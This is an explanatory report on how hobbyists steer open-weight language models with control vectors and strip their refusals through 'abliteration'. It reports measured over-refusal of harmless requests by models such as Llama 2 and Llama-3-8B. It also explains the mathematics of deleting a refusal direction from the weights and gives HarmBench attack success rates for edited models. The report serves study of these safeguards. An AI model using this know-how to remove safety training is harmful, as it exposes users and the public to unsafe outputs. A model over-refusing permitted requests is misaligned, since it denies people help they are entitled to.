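# Control vectors and refusal removal among hobbyist users of open-weight language models

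## What are open weights, refusals and directions inside a model?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers, while others publish them, which lets anyone download the model, run it at home and alter it. Since 2024, hobbyists have applied two results from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a trained model, to these published models. One is the control vector, which shifts a model's behaviour while it runs, for example towards a gloomier tone. The other is refusal ablation, which edits the weights so that the model rarely declines a request. Hobbyists call this edit "abliteration" and the edited copies "abliterated models".

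### A model as a file on someone's disk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review commissioned by the British government and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a range of access to models, from none for outsiders, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to the release of weights, data and training code together. Most developers who publish any of these components publish only the weights, so "open-weight" is a more accurate label than "open source". The same report puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so hobbyists have capable models to work with.

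The main obstacle to running an open-weight model at home is memory. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes if each weight takes 16 bits, which is more than many home computers can spare. Quantisation rounds each weight so that it fits into fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model needs about 4 gigabytes, but its answers are somewhat worse. Quantised models are usually stored in GGUF, a format that puts the weights and the information a program needs to load them in a single file. The format supports many levels of rounding, according to *GGUF* by Hugging Face, the site where hobbyists exchange models. It came out of llama.cpp, a local inference engine, which is software that runs a downloaded model on the user's own machine. The *GGUF quantization guide*, written by a home user, calls GGUF the de facto default. IBM's *GGUF versus GGML* says that GGUF models run on anything from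 high-end graphics cards to ordinary consumer processors.

A model running this way needs no internet connection, and its developer receives no record of what users ask it. The developer also cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which the *International AI Safety Report* considers a real barrier for casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere.

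A developer can ship a filter, a separate program that screens requests and answers, but this does not help much either because the user can leave it off. To stay with the model, a safeguard therefore has to be in the weights, which the user can also edit.

### How a model learns to refuse, and to refuse too much

The safeguard in the weights is mostly a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. After its first training, a model will continue nearly any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. In safety fine-tuning, some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal, and training adjusts the weights until such refusals become likely. Many developers add a stage that trains the model using human ratings of its answers.

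A model can learn to refuse from a few hundred examples. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned small models that had no earlier safety training on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples. The refusals had the usual form, a stock apology followed by an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets. It also complied with only 39% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, when asked how to blow up a balloon, it apologised and advised caution when handling balloons.

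Kim and Kim's explanation is that violent wording and the stock apology often appear together in the training examples, so the model learns to apologize in response to the wording alone, whatever the request's intent. They tested this by keeping the requests fixed and changing the answers. When they moved the apology to the end of the answer, compliance with harmless requests rose from 39% to 60%. When they removed the apology and kept only the explanation, it rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests also rose from 2% to 6% on one of the two test sets. These experiments isolate a cause, but they are small and far from a commercial developer's full training.

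The harmless requests came from *XSTest*, a test that Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) built after users complained about Llama 2. Its 250 safe prompts, such as a question about killing a Python process (a running computer program), share vocabulary with unsafe ones. With Meta's original standing instructions, the largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused most often when prompts named a plainly safe setting such as a video game, fully refusing 24 out of 25. Meta withdrew the standing instructions after this and other criticism. Without them, the model fully refused 14% of the safe prompts.

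Newer models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models, in part with *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. Llama-3-8B, which refused 11.12%, also refused to answer a user who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory. Over-refusal was almost uncorrelated with compliance on harmful prompts (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and gave unsafe answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. The second figure is less reliable, because the audit's two automatic judges agreed well on over-refusal but much less well on what counted as harmful compliance. Test designers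 also choose prompts that are likely to trigger false refusals, so the over-refusal rates overstate how often an ordinary user encounters one.

Hobbyists are right to complain that some models refuse many requests they should answer. But over-refusal seems to be a fault of particular training recipes, so a user who minds it could often switch to a better-calibrated model instead of removing refusal altogether.

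Some hobbyists object to developers deciding what a model should refuse, and would still object if it refused exactly what its developer intended. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, a program that automates refusal removal, objects in WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that "there's this very small set of entities that decide what is acceptable", by which he means the big AI companies.

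### Concepts as directions

To see how anyone could remove a habit like refusal without retraining the model, it helps to know how a model stores its intermediate work. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps for each token a running list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the residual stream. The list starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer of the network then reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the paper behind refusal ablation, write one layer's work as two additions:

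$$\tilde{x} = x + \mathrm{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

Here $x$ is the list the layer receives. Attention (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second part, MLP, processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, which doesn't record which layer contributed what. If a user's software adds its own numbers to the total between two layers, the later layers process them like any other contribution.

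A list of two numbers can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The values in the list at a given moment are the model's activations. Many researchers suspect that models represent concepts as directions in this space, so that the further the activations lie along a direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work that found directions for concepts such as truth, humour and sentiment. This is a working hypothesis, and even a direction that works may not fully capture how the model represents a concept. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) describes the evidence for a single refusal direction as mixed.

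Finding a direction takes subtraction. Suppose a toy model has a residual stream of only two numbers. A researcher runs it on many cheerful texts and many gloomy ones and records the activations each time. Individual texts vary: one cheerful text gives (3.4, 1) and another (2.6, 3). Averaging cancels much of that variation, and the mean for cheerful text comes out at (3, 2). The mean for gloomy text is (1, 2). The difference,

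$$(3, 2) - (1, 2) = (2, 0),$$

is the direction. The first number separates cheerful from gloomy text and the second does not. The length of the arrow, 2, is the typical distance between the two kinds. Researchers call the method difference in means. With harmful requests in place of the cheerful texts and harmless requests in place of the gloomy ones, it yields the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues needed only 128 requests of each kind to compute theirs.

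The subtraction captures every systematic difference between the two sets, including unintended ones. If the cheerful texts were also longer, the arrow would point partly towards length. Young cites an attempt by Petrov that used harmless requests matched by topic to the harmful ones and found no working refusal direction, which suggests that the choice of comparison set can matter a lot. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" as a label for what the arrow does, and allow that it may represent something closer to "harm" or "danger".

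### Adding, deleting and retraining

A difference between averages is only a correlation, so someone has to interfere with a direction to show that it affects behaviour. People often confuse three ways of changing what a model does.

One way to use a direction is to add it while the model runs. This is called steering, and the added direction is called a control vector. In the toy model, adding (2, 0) to a gloomy text's (1, 2) gives (3, 2), the average for cheerful text, and the later layers then process the text as if it were cheerful. Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the user can turn the effect up, down or off.

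Deleting the direction instead sets the component along the arrow to zero, so (3, 2) and (1, 2) both become (0, 2) and the later layers can no longer use that number to tell the two kinds of text apart. Software can do this while the model runs, but Arditi and colleagues showed that editing the weights so that no part of the model writes along the arrow has exactly the same effect. This weight edit is the form of refusal ablation that matters to hobbyists. It produces a new model file that looks and loads like the original, so the person who downloads it doesn't need steering software or any knowledge of how the edit works.

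Retraining removes refusals without using a direction. Someone fine-tunes the model on examples of the wanted behaviour, here harmful requests with compliant answers, which reverses safety training by the same means that installed it. Retraining works well and came before steering and ablation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several demonstrations. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing time, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples. Retraining does not always require the weights, since Zhan and colleagues removed protections from a closed model through its developer's paid fine-tuning service. Steering and ablation require access to the model's internals, so in practice outsiders can use them only on open-weight models.

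Arditi and colleagues put the cost of ablating a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. That is a fortieth of the $200 for training, though both figures are upper bounds on the cost of computing time and exclude labour. Most hobbyists could already afford $200, so the larger advantage may be that ablation needs no training run and no collection of harmful answers to train on. Arditi and colleagues concluded that their method "marginally lowers the bar" for unlocking open-weight models and does not substantially change the risk of releasing them.

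Two years later Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice tests models for AI developers, described a much bigger drop to WXXI News. He said that removing guardrails used to take a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that now anyone with a $400 laptop can do it. His company sells safety testing, and a laptop at that price will only handle small models. Still, his claim is compatible with the 2024 assessment, because Arditi and colleagues compared their method with the fine-tuning that experts could already do, while Schwartz was talking about people who have never read the paper but use what others have built from it.

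This report examines how much money, time and skill it takes to turn a published steering result into a model that anyone can misuse. The cost of computing time is the easiest part to estimate. The skill required is harder to estimate, because one competent person can modify a model and everyone else can download the result. Deleting a direction can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, but it doesn't make the model more competent, so its answers may still not work.

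## How do control vectors work in llama.cpp, and what do hobbyists do with them?

Control vectors are milder than refusal removal. Few people use them, and hobbyists use them mostly to change a model's mood or prose style. The steering result behind them took about eight months to get from a paper into a program that people run at home.

### From a paper to a home engine

In May 2023 researchers published work on steering GPT-2-XL, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019. In October 2023 a group from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and elsewhere published *Representation Engineering*, a paper on finding and using directions in a model's activations. The group read these directions, for example to check whether a model was lying, and added them to the activations to change what the model did. They were interested in safety, so they studied traits such as power-seeking. They also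 released their code.

Theia Vogel, a programmer who publishes as vgel, reused part of the researchers' code in *repeng* (2024), a small Python library that lets amateurs make a control vector in about a minute. The repository dates from 21 January 2024. In the accompanying blog post, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, vgel moved from the paper's safety questions to traits such as laziness, creativity and being high on psychedelic drugs. In *Representation Engineering*, posted on his programming blog on 18 February, Simon Willison (2024) recommended vgel's post and called the vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply".

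In vgel's example, the repeng library loads the open-weight model Mistral-7B at 16 bits per weight, which takes about 14 gigabytes, a drawback for home users. People who ran quantised models in llama.cpp needed the engine itself to add the vector. Pull request 5970 (a proposed code change that maintainers review before merging) gave it that ability. Users could then train a vector with repeng, export it as a GGUF file and load it in llama.cpp alongside a model at any level of quantisation.

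Some early users worked with modified copies of llama.cpp and repeng. One of them posted vectors on Hugging Face for a model called Miqu. ChuckMcSneed asked for the modifications on 19 March in *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng*, and the uploader provided them in trollkotze's *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng to run this stuff*.

On 15 June 2024 the llama.cpp project merged *cvector-generator* (2024), which lets the engine make control vectors as well as load them. According to the commit history of llama.cpp's *Add `cvector-generator` example*, an early draft wrote a file that the engine accepted as a control vector, but the steered model produced gibberish. The finished generator works on a quantised model, so users don't need the 16-bit weights. It can also run on an ordinary processor and doesn't require Python.

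repeng came less than four months after the paper, and the generator came 146 days after repeng. The whole route took eight months from October 2023, or thirteen from the GPT-2-XL work. Nobody had to discover anything new along the way. Volunteers rewrote a published procedure for software that hobbyists already had.

### Making a vector

The procedure starts with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. For a happiness vector, vgel wrote one prompt that tells the model to act extremely happy and another that tells it to act extremely sad. Both prompts end with the same opening words of an answer, such as "I am". For an honesty vector, vgel used about 300 short statements of fact as the answers and cut each one off at many points, which produced many more pairs.

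The program runs the model on both prompts and records the residual stream at the last token, after each layer. By that token, attention has carried the instruction forward, and the model is about to produce its next word in the assigned mood. The program subtracts the sad activations from the happy ones, pair by pair, then combines the differences into one direction. It does this separately for each layer because a concept's direction can differ between layers, so a control vector is a list of vectors, one per layer. On Mistral-7B, recording the activations took 48 seconds and computing the directions took 20.

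Suppose that in the two-number toy model of the previous section, three pairs of prompts give these activations at one layer:

| Pair | Happy prompt | Sad prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3.0, 1.0) | (1.0, 1.2) | (2.0, −0.2) |
| 2 | (4.0, 2.5) | (0.5, 2.5) | (3.5, 0.0) |
| 3 | (2.5, 0.4) | (2.0, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.2) |

The average difference is (2.0, 0.0), which can serve as the control vector for this layer. This is the difference-in-means method again, which llama.cpp has offered since 25 June 2024.

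repeng uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead, and llama.cpp offers that too. PCA finds the line along which a set of points spreads out most. It first subtracts the average from every point, which here leaves (0, −0.2), (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0.2). Nearly all the remaining spread is in the first number, so the principal component comes out at about (0.998, −0.067). That is almost the same direction as before, but with a length of 1.

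The two methods agree here because the happy prompt shifted the model toward happiness by amounts that varied between pairs. If the differences had instead been (2, −1), (2, 0) and (2, 1), the average would still be (2, 0). PCA would subtract that average, leaving (0, −1), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and return (0, 1), a direction unrelated to mood.

*Two bugs in repeng*, by bamdad, describes a case where this happens. When every pair uses the same positive prompt and only the negative one varies, PCA returns exactly the direction along which the negative prompts differ from each other. When bamdad computed the direction separately from each half of the data, the two results had a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.4 (1 would mean identical directions), compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. The report covers only this unusual set-up, and vgel's own recipe varies both prompts. But a user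 who makes the mistake still gets a vector file, and may conclude that steering doesn't work.

The wording of the prompts matters too, because any unintended difference between them ends up in the vector. For the psychedelic vector, vgel contrasted "high on psychedelic drugs" with "sober from psychedelic drugs", because plain "sober" would have brought in associations with alcohol. A vector for self-awareness had a problem that vgel could not fix. The steered model described itself as a system for understanding human emotions, and adding "mindfulness" to the prompts made it talk like a therapist.

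### What the strength setting does

Applying the vector takes one addition. At each chosen layer the engine replaces the residual stream $h$ with

$$h' = h + s \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the control vector for that layer and $s$ is a strength that the user picks. With $s = 0$ nothing changes.

Suppose a neutral text gives the toy model activations of (2.0, 1.5). Adding the control vector, (2.0, 0.0), at a strength of 0.5 moves them to (3.0, 1.5), close to the happy prompts' average of about (3.2, 1.3). A strength of −0.5 moves them to (1.0, 1.5), close to the sad average. A strength of 5 moves them to (12.0, 1.5), three times as far out as the happiest example in the table. The later layers never received such values in training, so there is no reason to expect sensible text from them.

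vgel added the vector at thirteen layers, from about the middle of Mistral-7B to shortly before its end. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so the activations shift more than the formula suggests.

When asked what being an AI feels like, the unmodified Mistral answered that it had no feelings. With the happiness vector added, it called being an AI "absolutely fantastic" and used emoji. With the vector subtracted, it wrote about feeling worthless and unappreciated.

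vgel varied the strength most thoroughly with the honesty vector. The model had to tell a boss why it was late for work after a party:

| Strength | What the model would tell the boss |
|---|---|
| −2 | The sky was green, and it had gone out on the moon |
| −1.5 | The party was a work event, and it had stayed to finish projects |
| −0.3 | It had stayed out too late at a "social gathering" |
| 0 | It had stayed up late because of "unforeseen circumstances" |
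| 2 | It would explain honestly and take responsibility |
| 3 | A global pandemic had caused a global pandemic, over and over |

Between −2 and −1.5, the answer changes from an absurd lie to one that an employee might tell. This is fine control, and vgel could not see an easy way to get it by wording a prompt. But honesty does not always increase with the vector's strength. At −0.3, which should have made the model slightly less honest than usual, its excuse was closer to the truth than the unmodified model's "unforeseen circumstances". These results are also single answers to one question, with the randomness switched off, so they are more useful as illustrations of what a vector can do than as measurements of it.

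The range of usable strengths is narrow. With the psychedelic vector in vgel's library, a strength of 1 produced a pitch for a television show full of vibrant colours, while a strength of 2.2 produced half a similar sentence and then a long string of the letter o. The range can also be asymmetrical, and trollkotze noted that using −2.0 in one direction and only +1.5 in the other can make sense.

vgel suspected that the pandemic came from superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap. A small push towards honesty then gives a tiny push towards whatever lies nearby, and a large push makes the neighbour visible. Or Mistral might simply associate the two topics.

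In *Great work!*, jukofyork, who makes control vectors, proposed a partial remedy for excessive strength. The method measures the length of the residual stream before adding the vector, then scales the result back to that length. In the toy model, the neutral activations (2.0, 1.5) have a length of 2.5. Adding the vector at a strength of 5 changes them to (12.0, 1.5), with a length of about 12.1, and rescaling brings them to roughly (2.5, 0.3). This restores the original length, but the second number has fallen from 1.5 to 0.3, so whatever it represented is now faint. Rescaling should therefore prevent some gibberish, but a strong vector would still crowd out the other information in the activations.

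It is also not obvious what a vector changes. vgel asked the model whether a person asking "How can I avoid going to prison?" had honest intentions. The model judged the person honest with the honesty vector added and dishonest with it subtracted. But vgel had made the vector by telling the model itself to be honest or untruthful. The vector may represent the concept of honesty in general, including honesty in other people, with the model's own honest behavior being one effect of it.

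### Sliders for fiction

The most developed hobbyist use is creative writing. The first test version of *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, a collection on Hugging Face, had separate vectors for a positive tone, darkness, law and chaos. Its motto was "So you like happy endings? Look elsewhere!!!" Later sets shift a model's writing along scales, such as from narration to dialogue or from a single village to a whole fictional universe.

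Control vectors suit fiction because a writer often wants more or less of some quality and can judge the amount by reading the output. vgel tested a creativity vector by having a model write a story about an idol. The unmodified model and the one steered away from creativity both made the idol a pop star, while the one steered towards creativity wrote about white-robed devotees chanting in a hall. vgel, who doesn't use language models for fiction, wasn't persuaded to start but thought the story about the devotees was "a step up".

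In December 2024, a user asked for a way to change the strength of control vectors while llama.cpp was running (*Feature Request*, 2024, issue 10685 on the project's list). The user had built a web page with sliders for several vectors, including one for ornate versus simple language. llama.cpp read the strengths only at startup, so moving a slider meant restarting the server and reloading the whole model. It could already change the strength of LoRA adapters (small add-on files that store the results of fine-tuning) while running. The request was still open on 26 May 2026, with two comments and four reactions, on a project with 110,169 GitHub stars (bookmarks from users who like a project).

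jukofyork found that combining vectors from eight sets worked inconsistently, and that some sets were much more correlated than others despite careful wording. If the "dark" and "chaotic" vectors point partly in the same direction, a writer who turns up both applies the shared part twice. According to *Creative Writing Control Vectors*, older versions of llama.cpp also loaded only the first vector and silently ignored the others when the files did not all end at the same layer.

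Around November 2024, llmixer adapted control vectors for ExLlamaV2, another local inference engine, in *ExllamaV2-Control-Vectors*. The port reads the GGUF files made for llama.cpp, and llmixer added jukofyork's rescaling. llmixer thought the rescaling worked but had not compared results with and without it.

All this activity is on a small scale. On 14 December 2024, vgel's library had 493 stars and 40 forks (copies that other programmers make to work on). By 11 January 2026 it had 675 stars, according to SourcePulse's *repeng*, a page that tracks code projects. Its growth had slowed from about 46 stars a month in its first eleven months to about 14 a month in the next thirteen. The Miqu vectors had six likes when, or shortly after, ChuckMcSneed asked for the patches to go with them. anotherjesse's *repeng*, on a hosting service, lets anyone try the library in a browser, and people had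 run it 206 times by August 2026.

Stars and likes are poor measures of use, and a locally run engine doesn't report which vectors it loads. Some people may use control vectors daily without leaving any trace. But the method could be popular only if these counts missed nearly all of its users.

### One model and one engine at a time

A control vector fits only the model it was made from. Its numbers correspond to positions in that model's residual stream, which another model, even one of the same size, has usually learned to use differently. Quantised copies of the same model can share a vector, since rounding the weights changes the activations only a little. For each new model, someone has to record activations again and find strengths that work. In late 2024 vgel noted that repeng's training failed on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts.

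llama.cpp also has to support control vectors for the model's architecture. It builds each architecture in a separate function with much duplicated code, which jukofyork called "a complete nightmare to work with". Anyone who adds an architecture has to remember to include the step that adds the control vector. In 2024 a contributor found that the code for Command R lacked this step, and the fix also covered Qwen2 and other models. Some later models lacked it too, and release b8416, in 2026, added control vectors to Qwen3.5, Qwen-Next and the remaining models without them.

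DwarfStar 4, or DS4, an engine released on 6 May 2026, included steering from the start (antirez, 2026, *ds4*). antirez, who created the widely used database Redis, first built DS4 to run a single model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Five days after its release, DS4 had 7,106 stars, more than ten times what repeng had collected in two years. Steering probably explains little of that. In a blog post, antirez attributed the sudden popularity to a nearly frontier-level model that fits in 96 or 128 gigabytes of memory, though he also mentioned that vector steering let him use the model "with more freedom".

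DS4 steers with a different formula, which DS4's *Directional Steering* gives as

$$y' = y - c\,(d \cdot y)\,d$$

Here $y$ is what one part of a layer adds to the residual stream, $d$ is a direction of length 1, and $d \cdot y$ measures how far $y$ points along $d$. The user chooses $c$. If $y$ is (2.0, 1.5) and $d$ is (1, 0), then $c = 1$ gives (0, 1.5), the deletion described in the previous section. Setting $c = -1$ gives (4.0, 1.5), so a negative value strengthens the trait. If $y$ is (0, 1.5), no value of $c$ changes it. DS4 scales the part of $y$ that lies along $d$, whereas ordinary addition shifts the output by a fixed amount regardless of $y$.

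The engine comes with one example, a direction for terseness that antirez made from 100 pairs of prompts. Asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 at $c = -1$ and 140 at $c = 1$. On another question, it wrote 44 words without steering and 171 at $c = 2$. At $c = -2$ or $-3$, it repeated itself on some prompts. The vector works, although users can get shorter answers without it.

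In one of a few more ambitious uses, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made a version of DS4 that steers the model to discuss contested questions instead of giving a fixed answer. By September 2026, DwarfStar's *ds4* engine had expanded its model list to include several DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen models, but by design it still cannot run most of the GGUF files on Hugging Face.

### Why edited files spread and vectors did not

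In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, published a week after DS4's release, Sean Goedecke gave several reasons why so few people steer models. The big laboratories can train a model to behave as they want. Most users reach models through a company's servers and can't access the activations. Until recently, he thought, no open-weight model was strong enough to be worth steering. And for most simple uses, a prompt is enough.

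The first three reasons may be true, but they cannot explain why edited models did better than steering, because they apply equally to refusal ablation. It also needs the weights, the laboratories have no use for it either, and hobbyists applied it to the same open-weight models in the same years.

The example vectors in DS4 and repeng mostly change tone, length or persona, and a user can ask for any of these in a sentence. When vgel tested this on the lie about the party, prompting Mistral to pretend to be untruthful produced a similar excuse. A vector differs from a prompt in that its strength can be set precisely and it keeps acting on every token. In another of vgel's tests, a user tried to get a car dealership's assistant to name the seventh planet by claiming that the question was about cars. The prompted model wrongly answered Saturn, while the steered model described the seventh car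 in its inventory. That persistence could be useful to a business, but a hobbyist at home is rarely trying to stop a user from overriding the model's instructions.

Refusal is harder to change by prompting, because developers train models to keep refusing when users ask them not to. Goedecke had not considered this at first, but added a note after readers, including antirez, pointed out that steering can change trained-in behaviour such as refusal where a prompt cannot. Demand for a steering tool is likely to be higher when prompting doesn't work.

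But demand alone doesn't explain why people edit the weights, since a vector can suppress refusals while the model runs. antirez argued in the same exchange that using a vector does less damage, because a user can apply only as much steering as a task needs and switch it off afterwards. People who want fewer refusals still mostly download edited models instead of adding a small vector file to the original, which suggests that quality doesn't decide their choice. A later section gives the download counts.

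The most likely reason is that vectors are harder for other people to use. To use someone else's vector, a hobbyist needs the exact model it came from, an engine that supports vectors for that architecture, and some patience to adjust the strength setting. An edited model needs none of this because it loads like the original in any engine. Its users accept some loss of quality for that convenience.

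DS4 removes the problem of engine support for the handful of models it runs, so it will test part of this explanation. Goedecke doubted that steering would do anything useful that prompts and training don't already do, but he expected an answer within six months, by November 2026.

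## How does removing one direction stop a model refusing?

Arditi and colleagues first described the edit behind abliterated models in April 2024, in a blog post called *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the full paper that June. They first looked for a circuit, the attention heads and neurons that turn a harmful request into a refusal. They found its rough outline but struggled to learn much from it. So they tried a coarser hypothesis, that many different harmful requests all produce the same signal in the residual stream, and that the model refuses when this signal is strong. If so, erasing the signal should stop refusals, and adding it while the model processes a harmless request should cause one.

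According to the post, the paper behind control vectors, *Representation Engineering*, had already found a harmfulness direction in the model Vicuna 13B, and adding it raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Steering models away from refusal had worked less well. In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues could do it for a model's multiple-choice answers, but not for the answers it wrote freely.

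### Choosing the direction

The paper covers 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The developers of Qwen and Yi taught refusal by fine-tuning on examples, while Google and Meta also trained Gemma and Llama on preferences between answers. The method worked on both groups, so the weakness doesn't seem to come from one way of training.

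For each model, Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests from public test sets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Chat software wraps every message in fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the markers between the request and the model's answer, then took the difference in means between the two sets, $r$.

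Each combination of layer and marker gives its own version of $r$, so the group had to choose among many candidates for each model. They tested the candidates on another 32 requests of each kind. A candidate had to stop refusals when deleted and cause them when added, and deleting it had to leave the model's output on harmless requests almost unchanged. They also ruled out the last fifth of the layers, which are close to the model's output, because deleting a direction there might work only by blocking the phrase "I cannot". The edited Llama-3 8B could still write out a stock refusal when asked to repeat one, which suggests that deleting the chosen direction does more than block a phrase.

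Because of this selection step, the paper shows only that each model tested has at least one candidate direction that works. Most of the candidates might not. The group call the paper an existence proof and say their way of extracting the direction is probably not the best one.

### Deleting it from the activations and from the weights

To delete the direction, first scale $r$ to length 1 and call the result $\hat r$. Then replace every activation $x$ with

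$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r^{\top} x)$$

where $\hat r^{\top} x$ is the component of $x$ along $\hat r$. Arditi and colleagues call this directional ablation. It is the same deletion that DS4 performs at $c = 1$, but on the whole residual stream.

In a toy model with three numbers in its residual stream and $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, a harmful request produces the activation (3, 1, 2). Its component along $\hat r$ is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, so ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.56, 2.08, 0) and leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2). A harmless request produces (2, −1.5, 2), whose component along $\hat r$ is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, so ablation doesn't change it.

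Deleting the direction once is not enough, because the next layer can add it back. The group therefore applied the formula for every token, after every addition to the residual stream. Editing the weights has the same effect, as a little algebra shows.

Everything in the residual stream comes from some matrix of weights. One matrix turns each token into its first list of numbers, and the output matrices of the attention and MLP parts add the rest. Suppose the stream holds $x$, and a matrix $W$ with input $t$ is about to add $Wt$. Ablating after the addition gives

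$$(x + Wt) - \hat r\hat r^{\top}(x + Wt) = (x - \hat r\hat r^{\top}x) + (W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W)\,t$$

If every earlier addition had the same treatment, $x$ has no component along $\hat r$ and the first bracket is simply $x$. The result is then exactly what the model would compute without any intervention if it had the matrix

$$W' = W - \hat r\hat r^{\top}W$$

in place of $W$. Nothing in $W'$ depends on the request, so whoever edits the model can compute it once for every matrix that writes to the stream and save the new weights.

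In the toy model, suppose $W$ is the single column (5, 0, 1) and the input is 2. The original matrix adds (10, 0, 2), which has a component of 6 along $\hat r$. Ablation removes that component, leaving (6.4, −4.8, 2). Editing the column first gives the same result. The column has a component of 3 along $\hat r$, and removing it leaves (3.2, −2.4, 1), which the input doubles to (6.4, −4.8, 2).

### Why subtraction does more damage

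A control vector can also suppress refusals. Subtracting the refusal direction moves harmful activations towards harmless ones, but it moves the harmless ones by the same amount:

| Request | Activation | Component along r̂ | After ablation | After subtracting 2.6r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 1, 2) | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08, 2) | (1.44, −1.08, 2) |
| Harmless | (2, −1.5, 2) | 0 | (2, −1.5, 2) | (0.44, −3.58, 2) |

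Ablation and subtraction have the same effect on the harmful request, but subtraction gives the harmless one a component of −2.6, a value that later layers may rarely have received in training. Arditi and colleagues give this explanation for their measurements on Llama-3 8B. Each operation cut refusals of harmful test requests from 95% to 1%. They also measured loss, which rises as a model gives less probability to a text, on answers that the original model had written to harmless instructions. Ablation raised the loss from 0.195 to 0.213, and subtraction raised it to 0.441. Loss was also higher after subtraction than after ablation in the other 12 models.

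Ablation leaves the harmless activation in the toy example unchanged because its component along $\hat r$ is exactly zero. In a real model, activations for harmless requests can have some component along $\hat r$, and ablation removes that too. It does little damage only if that component is already close to zero.

For comparison, the group fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 243 harmful requests with compliant answers. This brought refusals to zero and raised the loss to 0.273. Training took about ten minutes on one data-centre graphics card, not counting the time spent assembling the answers.

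### The results in 2024

The group counted refusals by searching answers for stock phrases, and used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether answers were unsafe. They needed both because the two measures can give different results. When someone asked an edited Llama-3 70B for irrefutable evidence that the Earth is flat, it agreed to help and then explained that the Earth is round. An edited Qwen 72B opened one answer with a refusal and then complied.

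To compare ablation with other attacks they used HarmBench, a standard test, with 159 harmful requests. A classifier decides how many answers count as successful attacks. The system prompt in the table is the developer's standing instructions to the model:

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
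| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only says that it is a helpful assistant, but this difference in wording doesn't explain the gap. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the attacks still succeeded 75.5% of the time on the 7B version and 78.0% on the 14B. Llama 2 seems to follow system prompts more closely in general. Across 12 prompts, the success rate of attacks on edited Llama-2 7B had a standard deviation of 23.3 points, against 5.9 for Qwen 7B. So an edited Llama 2 could still decline requests when its system prompt told it to, although it had mostly stopped declining them without such instructions. Hobbyists write the system prompt themselves or leave it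 out, so the last column matters most for them.

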